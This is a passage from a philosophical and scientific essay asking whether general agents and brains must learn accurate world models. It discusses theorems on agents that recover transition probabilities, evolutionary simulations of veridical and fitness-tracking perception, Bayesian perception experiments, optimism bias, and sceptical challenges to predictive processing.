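| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

An agent that performs badly on very long goals can thus reveal as much as a perfect agent with shorter ones. (The bound of 0.71 is uninformative, because an estimate of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5.) If the agent is nearly perfect and its goals are long, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. But the error can still be large relative to the probability of a rare event. For a transition that happens once in a thousand tries, a perfect agent with goals of depth 101 could leave an error of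 0.0045, more than four times the true probability, so the agent need not know whether the transition can happen at all.

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on one-step goals does not narrow the possible values of any transition probability. If both of a robot's actions open a door equally often, always choosing the first is perfect whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time. The agent's choices can show at most which action is better. The simulated bacterium's errors about tumbling were therefore harmless as long as it still ranked running above tumbling.

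Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, ten agents for each amount, and then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 10, the average error fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents to 0.066 for the most trained. With goals of depth 200, it fell from 0.155 to 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them, but the method still worked.

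The agents in this experiment learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment does not show whether agents without a built-in model acquire one. Goals deeper than 200 hardly improved the estimates, probably because the method was by then recovering the agents' learned models, including their mistakes.

### What "containing" a model means

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows a model is encoded in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it. An agent that had only stored the right action for every goal and situation would contain a model in this sense. Their conclusion that general agents must learn a world model is therefore correct about the information encoded in the agent's behaviour, but it leaves open how the agent works inside.

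They also note that an agent can achieve every goal in an unchanging world without knowing which of two things in the same time step causes the other. If rain and the sensor reading belong to the same state, a model in which rain causes wet readings and a model in which wet readings cause rain can give identical transition probabilities. The agent would need to know the direction to cope with interventions on either one. Adapting to a changed world therefore takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one.

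Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, object that the goals in the theorem feel unnatural, and consider an agent that maximises a single reward. Such an agent can be perfect at its task and reveal almost nothing about the rest of its environment. With s states and a actions, there are aˢ ways to assign one action to each state. If we know nothing about the environment at the start, each assignment is equally likely to be the best, so learning which one is best provides exactly s log₂ a bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities.

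For intermediate cases, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that good performance on a small set of goals guarantees accuracy only for some of the transitions. We would expect the same of an animal with several needs but no use for most of what happens around it.

### When the state is hidden

These results would matter less for predictive processing if the agent had to see the true state, because the theory is about brains that don't. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and see only observations. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that could fail half the time might be choosing by tossing a coin. Cifuentes also shows that a perfect agent needs to handle only choices between two sequences of sub-goals, and that these simpler goals give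 more precise estimates.

In Cifuentes's proof, an agent must know a world's transition probabilities to choose well, even if every state looks the same, because he states the goals in terms of hidden states. The agent's first choice depends on knowing which hidden event is more likely, but after that, moving at random is good enough. It can then achieve a goal without ever finding out. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only observations, a perfect agent may not need the true probabilities.

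In the rain example, an agent whose only goal is to predict its sensor does equally well whether it misjudges the sensor or has the matching model. But suppose it should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 30%. After a dry reading, the agent that misjudges the sensor gives rain a probability of 39% and carries the umbrella, although the true chance is 3%. The error now matters because the agent's success depends on the weather and not just on the reading.

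Nayebi states the agent's tasks as bets on future observations. He needs only good performance on average, and allows the agent to choose at random. Suppose an event has a probability m above or below one half, and the agent's regret on the bet is δ, meaning that its chance of winning falls short of the best possible by a fraction δ. Then it bets the wrong way with probability

δ(1 + 2m) / 4m.

An agent with a regret of 3% bets the wrong way 4% of the time on an event with a probability of 0.8, but 77% of the time on one with a probability of 0.51. To perform well, an agent must therefore usually be right about clear cases, but it can often be wrong about near toss-ups.

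To predict well, an agent sometimes has to remember more than the latest reading. The agent that stays in either the wetter or the drier of two towns should bet on wet after two wet readings and then a dry one, but on dry after three dry readings. The latest reading is dry in both cases, so an agent that remembered only that reading would have to bet the same way in both and would often lose. Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret cannot merge histories like these in memory.

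But he also proves that even perfect bets don't generally reveal the agent's forecasts, since an agent should bet the same way whether an event has a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. To recover the probabilities, we would have to let the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. Even then, we recover only predictions about observations, not the world's hidden states. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav likewise recover a model of how observations change, for agents that can repeatedly start again.

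### Which views the theorems support

The theorems support a compromise between the view that models need only be useful for action and the view that they must share the world's structure. An agent with one simple task needs only a very limited model, as defenders of action-oriented models claim. But as its tasks multiply, its model must be more accurate to be useful. An agent with long and varied goals must be right about the transitions those goals depend on, and one that must also cope with interventions has to be right about what causes what. This last requirement is the best argument so far for shared causal structure, because it concerns relations between causes.

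Richens and Everitt start with a list of environmental variables and show that the agent must know how they are related. They don't show that an agent has to divide the world into those variables, or that its brain has a part for each one, so their result doesn't establish a unique internal model. Someone who thinks the model is the scientist's description of the agent, not something inside it, can accept every theorem here, because in each case an outside observer works out the model from what the agent does.

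The view that a model need only make the same predictions as a correct one is most plausible when an agent's success depends only on its observations. An animal's success seems to depend on more than that. A poisonous berry harms an animal that never senses the poison, and if the animal dies, it cannot learn from later observations. The theorems therefore imply more accurate models for animals whose ancestors had to cope with many hidden dangers and changing conditions, but they do not establish how varied those conditions were.

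## Whether useful perception tends to be accurate

Many vision scientists assume that accurate perception helps animals survive, and that natural selection has therefore made perception largely accurate. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman disagrees. His interface theory of perception compares the objects people see to icons on a computer's desktop. A file's icon may be blue and rectangular although the file is neither, and the icon is useful partly because it hides the circuitry. In *Objects of consciousness* (2014), he and Chetan Prakash accept that perceptions carry information about fitness, meaning how much something helps or harms an animal's survival and reproduction. Hoffman and Prakash argue that people should therefore take a snake seriously, but that this does not mean the world contains anything like the snake they see.

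One of Hoffman's examples is an Australian beetle whose males try to mate with beer bottles, apparently because the bottles are brown and shiny like the females. But Martínez (2019) notes in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* that the beetle may be correctly perceiving a shiny brown surface and only responding to it wrongly. Hoffman's argument depends more on mathematical models, which define exactly what an animal perceives.

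### When a middling amount is best

Suppose an animal needs some water but can drown in too much. Pools come in eleven equally common sizes, with payoffs of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 from smallest to largest. The animal can see a pool only as red or green, and it has to choose between two randomly encountered pools.

| What the animal sees as green | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it chooses at random) | 10.2 |
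| The eight largest sizes | 11.9 |
| The five middle sizes | 13.6 |

The animal in the second row perceives amount, since every green pool is larger than every red one. No other cut-off would serve it better. The animal in the last row perceives only payoff and does best, although it cannot tell a puddle from a lake.

This advantage depends on the shortage of colours. With eleven colours, an animal that perceived amount could always pick the better pool. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, checked every way of grouping four states of the world for three simple tasks. One grouping carries one bit of information and is enough to solve a task every time, while another carries 1.5 bits but gives the right answer only 75% of the time because it merges the wrong states. But in all 135 cases where one grouping kept every distinction that another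 made and added more, the finer grouping did at least as well. Discarding a distinction helps only if it saves resources or makes room for a more useful distinction.

Perceiving only payoff also has a disadvantage that the table leaves out. The psychologist Barton Anderson objected that such an animal can tell that its situation is bad, but not whether it has too much or too little of something. If it saw a red pool, it would not know whether rain would make the pool better or worse.

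### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) compares two strategies for an animal choosing between sensations. The "Truth" strategy finds the state of the world that most probably caused each sensation, then picks the sensation whose most probable cause has the higher fitness. The "Fitness-only" strategy picks the sensation with the higher expected fitness, averaged over all its possible causes. In the paper's example, an animal may meet three foods, each of which produces either sensation A or sensation B.

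| Food | How common it is | Chance of sensation A | Chance of sensation B | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Second | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Third | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Sensation A most probably comes from the second food, which has a benefit of 4, and sensation B from the third, which has a benefit of 3. The Truth strategy compares these two benefits and chooses A. But B has a 20% chance of coming from the first food, which is far better than the others, so B is worth 6.6 on average and A only 5.

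The theorem states that if an animal has n possible sensations, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth with a probability of at least (n − 3) / (n − 1). This is 78% for ten sensations and 98% for a hundred. In a very large population, the dominated strategy dies out. Prakash and colleagues make these assumptions:

- Both strategies use the same sensations, the correct prior and the correct chance of each sensation in each state. Both also have the fitness value of every state.
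- The animal has one need at a time, so each state has a single fitness value. This value may change, as long as it is always the same for both strategies.
- The Truth strategy ignores every possible cause except the most probable one.
- The probability in the theorem covers all possible priors and fitness functions, with no connection between the two.

The result depends largely on the third assumption. An animal that used all its knowledge of the foods to make the best choice would also pick B, so the Truth strategy loses because it leaves some of its accurate information unused.

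The proof's last assumption, that the two strategies' top-ranked sensations are unrelated, is also doubtful. If each sensation could come from only one state, the two strategies would always agree, however many sensations there were. They will also tend to agree if the possible causes of a sensation have similar payoffs. Real payoffs often vary smoothly. For example, a pool with slightly more water is usually about as good as one with slightly less.

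The same issue affects a result from Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020). In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, they ask whether the structures people perceive also exist in the world, and show that a randomly chosen payoff function will almost never preserve a structure such as an order. For example, eleven pools with different payoffs can be ranked by payoff in about 40 million ways, and only two of these follow the order of size (smallest to largest, or the reverse). But real payoffs aren't drawn at random from all the possibilities. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has called it unwarranted to assume that payoffs have little to do with the structure of the world.

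### Perception that serves several goals

Martínez accepts that a middling amount of a resource is often best, but argues that this favours accurate perception once an animal has to combine different kinds of information. In his model, an animal chooses among three resources, and a cue between 0 and 1 determines which of four signals it receives about each one. If the payoff peaks at 0.5, the animal earns at most 0.48 on average with signals that preserve the order of the cue, and at most 0.67 with signals that track payoff.

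He then adds a second source of information, based on bark beetles that choose trees by both smell and colour. When the bark is dark, the payoff peaks at a smell of 0.2, and when it is light, at 0.8. Signals that preserve the order of the smell now yield a payoff of 0.66. Signals meant to follow both payoff curves at once yield only 0.44, because they group together smells that are good in different contexts.

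Part of this gap comes from the decision rule, because Martínez lets the beetle with the truthful signals prefer weak smells on dark bark and strong smells on light bark, while beetles with the other signals follow a fixed ranking. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, make a fairer comparison. All their simulated agents know the current payoffs and choose the colour with the higher expected payoff, but none can change which resources it sees as red or green.

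Each simulation started with 1,000 agents whose colours were random. The agents made 100 choices per generation among resources of eleven sizes, and those that earned more had more offspring. Berke and colleagues counted an agent's perception as veridical if a single cut-off separated red from green. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks, where a task is one way of assigning payoffs to the resources. Veridical perception became the most common kind in 8% of simulations with one task, 12% with five and 97% with 2,000. In separate simulations with only two tasks, it became the most common kind every time if the tasks were very different, but only about 10% of the time if they were nearly identical.

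These agents are veridical only in a weak sense, since most of them can tell only whether a resource is in the smaller or larger half. The result also depends on neighbouring resources having similar payoffs, as Berke and colleagues acknowledge. If payoffs varied randomly from one resource to the next, grouping neighbours together would not help.

Dalla Riva (2026, *Between Interface and Truth*) explains the pattern with a measure of how harmful it is to confuse two states. The measure is the squared difference between the states' payoffs, averaged over the animal's tasks. Suppose a frog lays its eggs in brackish pools and finds most of its food in fresh ones, an example based on one from Berke and colleagues. Suppose also that fresh, brackish and salty pools are equally common, and that their respective payoffs are 0, 1 and 0 for eggs and 1, 0.5 and 0 for food. If the frog has only two percepts,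 it has to confuse at least one pair of pool types.

| Pools that the frog confuses | Cost if both tasks are equally frequent | Cost if it feeds twice as often as it lays |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh and salty | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Fresh and brackish | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| Brackish and salty | 0.625 | 0.50 |

If the tasks are equally frequent, the frog should confuse the lowest and highest saltiness, as interface theory predicts. If it feeds twice as often, it should confuse neighbouring levels, which preserves their order. With a third percept, it can tell all the levels apart. Dalla Riva proves that selection favours keeping exactly the distinctions an animal's tasks require, if the animal has enough percepts and mutation can produce the best arrangement. Distinctions that never affect fitness can disappear.

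In Dalla Riva's simulations, the share of agents with veridical perception ranged from none to 63% depending on the set of tasks, but average error was nearly the same. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that perception is accurate. Angelucci and colleagues add, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, that seemingly useless information can increase fitness in a changing environment, up to a point.

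### What carries over to predictive processing

The winning strategy in "fitness beats truth" averages over the exact posterior, which is the distribution the brain approximates according to predictive processing. The theorem therefore doesn't count against accurate generative models. Prakash and colleagues could reply that an animal needs no posterior because evolution could give it a fixed preference for B over A, but that preference works only until the payoffs change. Suppose the animal has eaten its fill of the first food, so that the benefit falls from 20 to 2. Sensation A is now worth 3.6 on average and B only 3. An animal with an accurate model can work this out immediately, but one with a fixed preference will keep choosing B.

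Predictive processing also gives brains a reason to distinguish between things that have the same payoff. An animal that cannot tell a puddle from a lake will be surprised when it steps into one of them. Learning from that prediction error should help it tell them apart, even if both are equally bad to drink from. But a brain that gives such errors little weight, as Clark describes, might never learn the difference.

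The argument from multiple goals is harder to apply to predictive processing, because Berke and colleagues assume that goals cannot change what an agent perceives. In support, they cite illusions that persist even when people know they are illusions, but they acknowledge that the assumption is controversial. They also accept that goals can direct attention, which proponents of predictive processing explain as a change in the precision of sensory signals. A frog that could weight its senses one way when hungry and another way when about to lay eggs might manage with a separate interface for each task.

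The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a proponent of predictive processing, writes that people perceive the world "not *as it is*, but *as it is useful for us*". Lundh (2026), in a review of Seth's *Being You*, replies that usefulness can be a physical relation. A step that is knee-high for an adult is not knee-high for a child, and both can see correctly whether they can climb it. This reply works for things like steps and pools, but not against Hoffman's claim that space itself is part of the perceptual interface. None of the simulations tests that claim, because they all begin with a world the modeller has already described.

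They also test only which states an animal groups together. An animal could rank every pool correctly by size and still have a badly wrong prior about how common each size is. Experiments on human perception come closer to testing priors.

### Edges and moving shapes

In *Cardinal rules* (2011), Girshick, Landy and Simoncelli compared people's assumptions about the orientation of edges with the orientations of edges in photographs. Participants saw two arrays of small striped patches and judged which was tilted further clockwise on average. In some arrays all the patches had the same tilt, and in others the tilts were scattered, which made the average harder to judge. People judged tilts near horizontal and vertical more precisely than other tilts. They also saw scattered arrays as closer to horizontal or vertical than uniform ones with the same average tilt.

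A prior would have this effect because it pulls uncertain estimates further than certain ones. Suppose that near vertical the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees for a uniform array and 10 for a scattered one. If both arrays are tilted 10 degrees from vertical, the best estimates are 9.9 degrees for the uniform array and 8 for the scattered one. Girshick and colleagues worked backwards from people's biases and variability to infer their priors. The inferred priors peaked at horizontal and vertical, and matched the distribution of edge orientations that the researchers measured in photographs.

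An accurate model can therefore produce inaccurate percepts. The prior is accurate about edges in general, but in this example it biases individual judgements by a few degrees. Removing this bias would make perception worse on average, because over many arrays whose tilts follow the prior, the bias reduces the typical error for scattered arrays from 10 degrees to about 8.9.

This result is consistent with every view of accuracy. On the structural view, the prior is accurate because it matches how common each orientation is. Since the photographs record the kind of input that eyes receive, we would also expect the match if a model only had to predict observations. Defenders of action-oriented models can point out that nearly everything people do depends on edges. The result is also consistent with interface theory, because the Fitness-only strategy uses the correct prior too. A mismatch would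 have been more informative, because it would have counted against the structural and behavioural views.

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, explained several illusions with a model that combines noisy measurements of motion with a single assumption, a prior that favours slow speeds. In one illusion, people correctly see a thin, slanted rhombus move horizontally at high contrast, but at low contrast it seems to move diagonally. A fat rhombus seems to move horizontally even at low contrast.

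In the model, the difference arises because an edge shows how fast it is moving at right angles to itself but not along its length. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so they give good evidence about motion across them but poor evidence about motion along them. When contrast is low, the prior reduces the estimated motion along the edges much more than the estimated motion across them, which changes the apparent direction.

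For example, suppose a rhombus has two edge directions that differ by 20 degrees and moves at 45 degrees to its long axis. If the variance of the noise is one tenth that of the prior, the model's estimated direction is off by 23 degrees and its estimated speed is 28% too low. If the noise variance is a hundred times smaller, the direction is off by less than half a degree. If the edges are at right angles, the prior shrinks both components of the velocity equally, so the estimated direction is correct at any contrast.

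In the low-contrast case, people clearly misperceive both speed and direction. It is less clear whether the prior is right. Most surfaces stay still most of the time, so a preference for slow motion is plausible, but Weiss and colleagues assumed it rather than measuring motion in natural scenes. Their success shows that people see as if slow motion were common. A bias towards slowness that was useful for some other reason would explain the illusions equally well.

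*Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) examines how much detail people represent. In earlier experiments, participants briefly saw an array of coloured circles and were asked for the most common colour. They seemed to retain very little about the other colours. The paper describes three experiments in which success depended more and more on those other colours. A model with only a summary of the display fitted people's choices best in the first experiment, a model with the two most common colours in the second, and a model with the whole distribution in the third. We would expect this from Dalla Riva's theory if perception can adapt within a task. But the experiments did not compare people's priors with their environment, so the coarse representations may have been incomplete without being wrong.

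### Catching a ball in orbit

In *Does the brain model Newton's laws?*, McIntyre, Zago and colleagues (2001) tested whether astronauts in orbit would still expect a ball coming from above to accelerate, as it would on Earth. The astronauts, on a space shuttle, caught a ball that a device launched towards them at one of three constant speeds, from 0.7 to 2.7 metres per second. Recordings of their muscle activity showed that they prepared for the impact too early, as if the ball were accelerating. They still did so near the end of a mission of about two weeks, although they knew they were weightless.

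Some arithmetic shows the size of error to expect. Suppose a catcher tenses her arm when she expects the ball in 0.2 seconds. On Earth, a ball now falling at v metres per second covers

0.2v + ½ × 9.81 × 0.2² ≈ 0.2v + 0.196 metres

in that time, so she tenses when the ball is that far away. In orbit the ball needs 0.2 + 0.196/v seconds to cover the same distance. She is therefore 0.28 seconds early for a ball at 0.7 metres per second but only 0.07 seconds early at 2.7. Her assumption is accurate everywhere she has lived, and wrong in orbit by the whole of Earth's gravity, yet it costs her only a fraction of a second.

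Of these studies of human perception, this one best distinguishes the positions. A catcher who relied only on what she could see, dividing the ball's distance by its speed, would have timed the catch exactly right in orbit but too late on Earth. The astronauts moved too early in orbit, so they were not using this strategy, the simplest available. The result is also hard to reconcile with the version of synchrony that defines the generative model by actual long-run frequencies. On that version, the model could be wrong about orbit only if the astronauts had not yet settled into a steady state there.

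The experiment does not show that the brain has a variable for gravity. The rule "tense when the ball is 0.2v + 0.196 metres away" produces the same errors, and a person could learn it by catching balls without representing why it works. Defenders of action-oriented models can therefore accept the finding, as can someone who thinks gravity appears only in the scientist's description.

Changing the task could help decide between these explanations. If the catcher had to wear a heavy glove and start 0.3 seconds ahead, the right distance on Earth would become 0.3v + 0.44 metres. Someone whose brain uses the acceleration due to gravity as a separate quantity could adjust at once, while someone who had learned only the old rule would need practice.

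### Optimism and other useful errors

These priors are, or may be, at least roughly right about the environment in which people acquired them. Optimism bias, by contrast, means overestimating the chance of good outcomes and underestimating the chance of bad ones. Researchers have reported it in people and many other animals, including rats, bees and fish. In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, Fisher and Hohwy (2024) argue that active inference makes such a bias likely, because agents act to make their expectations come true and look for evidence that confirms them.

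Optimists maintain their bias by learning more from good news than from bad, but the outcomes they observe still limit the error. Suppose an agent moves its estimate of the chance of success a fifth of the way to 100% after each good outcome, and a tenth of the way to 0% after each bad one. If the true chance is 50%, the estimate will settle around 67%. If the true chance is 10%, it will settle around 18%, and if success is impossible, it will fall to zero.

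According to Fisher and Hohwy, optimism helps mainly by getting agents to try things. Someone who overestimates how much exercise reduces the risk of cancer will exercise more, and will be better off even if the benefit is smaller than expected. Optimism does harm where there are too few good outcomes to find. In research they describe, optimists had a better immune response than pessimists under brief stress, but a worse one when the stress lasted more than a week. Fisher and Hohwy suggest that optimists keep struggling with a problem they cannot solve, while pessimists leave it alone.

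This explains why optimism can be better than pessimism, but not why it should be better than accuracy. It may be better because it makes up for short-sightedness. Suppose an activity gains or loses one point each time, and its chance of success is 70% in half of all environments and 20% in the other half. An agent that correctly puts the overall chance at 45% and looks only one step ahead will never try it, but an optimist will. If ten tries are enough to reveal which environment the optimist is in, and it stops if the environment is bad, then over a hundred rounds it will gain an average of 40 points in good environments and lose an average of 6 in bad ones. But an accurate agent that valued information would try the activity too, so the false belief is useful only because the agent doesn't value information.

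Fisher and Hohwy also suggest that optimism may not be irrational, because it may reflect a belief that missing an opportunity is worse than trying and failing. That belief would explain why optimists act as they do, but someone could hold it and still estimate the odds of success correctly. Researchers testing optimism commonly ask people to estimate those odds. If the estimates are too high, the belief about missed opportunities cannot explain the error on its own.

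Some useful errors benefit a group more than the individual. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) describes simulated agents that act rationally on their beliefs about the payoffs. In some environments they evolved false beliefs that led them to cooperate. These beliefs survived even though an agent that suddenly saw the true payoffs could have done better in the short term by exploiting its neighbours.

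Such cases fit more easily with the view that models are for action than with the view that models succeed by sharing the world's structure. But they depend on considerable accuracy elsewhere, as do the false predictions that may be needed to start a movement. The person who overestimates the benefits of exercise is still right that exercise helps, and the cooperating agents still have to know which action counts as cooperation.

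## Whether an agent can know that its model is accurate

Girshick and colleagues could check people's priors about edges against photographs. A brain cannot check its own model against the world like this, because everything it learns about the world reaches it as sensory input, and it needs the model to interpret that input. In *The self-evidencing brain*, Hohwy argues that predictive processing therefore implies an "evidentiary boundary" between the brain and the causes of its input. In his book *The self-evidencing agent* (2026), he calls the agent's situation "profound epistemic solitude". The agent can only vary its model and observe the input that follows.

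Predictive processing invites an old kind of scepticism. A brain in a vat that received exactly the signals it would get in an ordinary body could never tell the difference. If a brain starts out a million times more confident that it has a body than that it is in a vat, a lifetime of experience will not change that ratio, because both possibilities predict the same signals.

Fabry argues in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary* that predictive processing allows the body and the environment, as well as the brain, to help explain cognition. Even if she is right, the agent still faces the problem of knowing whether its model is accurate, because a whole organism also has access only to the signals that cross its surface.

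### Whether self-evidencing is circular

Hohwy borrowed the term "self-evidencing" from the philosophy of science. The hypothesis that it is raining explains a wet reading, and the wet reading is evidence for rain. On his account, the observations that an agent's model explains are evidence for the whole model in the same way. He admits that this might look "perniciously circular".

This circularity is harmless as long as the observation could have counted against the belief. The rain agent whose model matches the world starts with a 20% belief in rain, which rises to 69% after a wet reading and falls to 3% after a dry one. It expects wet readings on 26% of days, so the average of its later beliefs is 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.03, or about 0.2, the same as its starting belief. The agent therefore cannot expect that checking its sensor will, on average, make it more confident of rain.

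However, the agent also relies on its model to estimate the sensor's reliability. The agent that misjudges its sensor passes the same test, since its beliefs of 81% and 39% average to its prior of 50%. A second sensor could reveal the mistake, but the agent would have to make assumptions about that sensor's reliability too.

Fisher and Hohwy relate this to a debate about what justifies beliefs. Foundationalists think that some basic beliefs need no support from others, while coherentists think that beliefs justify one another by fitting together. Self-evidencing looks closer to coherentism, and Fisher and Hohwy accept that a whole system of beliefs could fit together and still be false. But they point out that the agent does not control its input, so someone who expects coffee in a house without any will keep getting prediction errors. They suggest a mixed view, "foundherentism", in which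 beliefs must fit both each other and the sensory evidence. This rules out much wishful thinking, but the beliefs of the agent with the misjudged sensor meet both conditions.

### Whether lasting success would be a miracle

Fisher and Hohwy concede that an agent cannot rule out being a brain in a vat, but they think that success gives it a reason to believe that its model is partly right. They adapt the *no-miracles argument* from the philosophy of science, which holds that it would be a miracle if a scientific theory kept making successful predictions without being true to some degree. Similarly, if the world contained no coffee, cups or cupboards, it would be a miracle if acting on beliefs about them reliably produced the experience of coffee. Fisher and Hohwy conclude that a successful agent's beliefs about the causes of its input cannot always be "wholly false".

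That conclusion is modest. The agent with the misjudged sensor is right that wet readings are more common in rain, so its model is partly true, but it greatly overestimates the chance of rain after a dry reading. Its predictive success is no miracle, because its mistake about the sensor offsets its mistake about the weather.

The argument also depends on how many inaccurate models there are. Suppose that one model in a thousand is accurate and always succeeds, and that each of the others has a 1% chance of succeeding by luck. About ten inaccurate models will then succeed, so a successful model has only a 9% chance of being the accurate one. If a second test eliminates 99% of the inaccurate models that passed the first, the chance rises to 91%. More tests will raise it further, but only if the inaccurate models make different predictions from the accurate one. If three of them make exactly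 the same predictions as the accurate one, and all four were equally probable at the start, the chance cannot exceed 25%.

What counts as success also matters. In his book, Hohwy derives self-evidencing from the conditions for any self-organising thing to exist. On this account, survival is weak evidence of accuracy, because bacteria survive too. The theorems about agents with many goals offer a better version of the argument because they specify how much an agent must know to succeed at which tasks. However, they define success by what happens in the world. A brain in a vat could seem to itself to have reached the kitchen without having done so, so an agent cannot use these theorems to answer the sceptic.

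Hohwy develops a further argument about sceptical scenarios in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*. Descartes imagined a demon who deceives a person about everything. As Fisher and Hohwy summarise the argument, the victim's beliefs and preferences must influence the demon for the victim to continue to exist. When the victim reaches for a cup, for example, the demon has to supply the feeling of a cup and make it feel lighter as she drinks. The demon must therefore keep track of something that behaves like a cup. The victim's model would be right about how her sensations depend on one another and on her actions, though wrong about what produces them.

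### Kantian idealism and structural realism

Immanuel Kant's transcendental idealism holds that people know objects only as they appear, in forms such as space and time that the mind contributes, and not as they are in themselves. The philosopher Tobias Schlicht argues that predictive processing is committed to the same view. According to *A metaphysics for predictive processing* (Hohwy, 2025), Schlicht thinks this commitment undermines the theory's claims to be complete, realist and naturalist.

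If people experience only what their models present, the same is true of the brains that neuroscientists study. Predictive processing would then describe a brain that appears within someone's model, not whatever produces the model. This would threaten the theory's realism, because theorists would have no access to the real causes of experience. It would also threaten the theory's naturalism, because natural science would cover only appearances and so could not explain where they come from. And the theory would be incomplete, since it would leave out the thing that does the modelling. Laiho and Arstila (2026), in *More than roots*, report a similar objection from phenomenology, that the brain is itself a "representational construct". Thompson, in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, objects to Seth's description of perception as "controlled hallucination" by arguing that if reality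 is a hallucination, so is the theory that it is one.

Thompson's objection works against anyone who claims that there is nothing but hallucination. But a theory of the brain can be true even though a brain came up with it, just as a mapmaker can draw an accurate map of her own city, including the house in which she drew it. The objection does show that neuroscience cannot refute the sceptic, because neuroscientists have to trust their senses to do neuroscience. They can only check that their results are consistent with that trust. They would have a serious problem if predictive processing implied that brains are usually wrong about things like laboratory instruments, but it does not.

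Laiho and Arstila compare predictive processing with Kant's own texts and conclude that it is a modern variant of Kantianism. In both, the mind structures experience from the top down and has no direct access to what lies beyond it. Both attribute error to the interpretation of sensory input, not to the input itself. But Laiho and Arstila also find two differences. Kant's forms of space and time are fixed conditions of any experience, whereas in predictive processing even the most abstract priors are learned and remain open to revision. Kant also restricted knowledge of causes to the world of appearances, while predictive processing holds that the brain infers the hidden causes behind appearances, which Kant would have considered impossible. On this reading, the theory is less idealist than Schlicht's charge suggests, but it needs to justify the claim that we can know more than Kant allowed.

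Some philosophers accept idealism. *Cognitive Metaphysics* (2025) proposes a "Kantian–idealist framework" in which material reality is a model built by the brain. This view is hard to state consistently, because the brain is itself material and would have to be part of the model it builds.

Hohwy instead defends structural realism, which he traces to Helmholtz's response to Kant. Helmholtz thought of sensations as signs of their causes, not pictures of them. The word "rain" is not wet, but someone who regularly hears it before getting wet can learn how the two are related. In the same way, people can know how the causes of their sensations are related without knowing what those causes are intrinsically.

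Laiho and Arstila recount two objections by George Berkeley. The first is that an idea can resemble only another idea, to which the structural realist can reply that two very different things can share a pattern of relations. The second is that the mind could never verify a resemblance between its ideas and the world, since it has only its own ideas to compare. Structural realism does not answer this second objection. An agent that misjudges how often rain produces wet sensor readings is wrong about a relation, and an agent that can only observe may be unable to tell whether rain causes wet readings or the reverse. So some of the world's structure can be as inaccessible to an agent as the world's intrinsic nature. How much is inaccessible depends on the agent's senses and on what it can do.

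### Ordinary objects and real patterns

Gładziejewski has worked out the case for trusting perception in more detail. He argues against philosophers who doubt that the world really divides into objects such as dogs and trees. They say that a creature with a different visual system might see a dog and the tree trunk next to it as a single object, a "trog". They argue that people see dogs and trees because of built-in rules for grouping what they see, and that these rules have nothing to do with which objects exist.

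Gładziejewski, in *Un-debunking ordinary objects with the help of predictive processing*, replies that the brain groups features in whichever way best predicts its input. Suppose that in each second a dog is equally likely to move or stay still, and that its head and tail always move together. A model that assigns both to one object has to predict one uncertain event per second, with a surprisal of 0.693 nats, while a model that treats them as unrelated has to predict two, with a total surprisal of 1.386 nats. After ten seconds, the evidence favours the single-object model by about a thousand to one.

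This is a good reason to think the dog's parts move together. Whether they also make up an object is a separate question. Gładziejewski concedes that if there were no chairs, only atoms arranged in the shape of chairs, people would still perceive chairs.

A critic could object that the whole inference depends on priors, which may be badly wrong. Gładziejewski answers that brains can revise them. He cites experiments in which contrary evidence changed even people's assumptions that light comes from above and that objects move slowly. He also argues that agreement is a sign of truth, and points to agreement among the senses and among people from different cultures, who arrive at much the same idea of a physical object. Agreement between people is weaker evidence than agreement between senses, because people with similar brains also share illusions, while sight and touch are less likely to be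 wrong in the same way.

In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (2025), Gładziejewski defends a more cautious realism. He adopts Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. Nobody can choose which patterns are in the data, so a model that captures them gets something objectively right. This is true even for a brain in a vat, which receives the same signals as its ordinary twin and so has the same patterns in its data. Its belief that there is a door ahead is as accurate as its twin's, but neither can tell whether a piece of wood or a piece of software plays the role of the door. Gładziejewski also argues that this kind of knowledge does not extend to any intrinsic properties of things, or to the deeper physical structure that perception does not reveal, although science may discover some of that structure.

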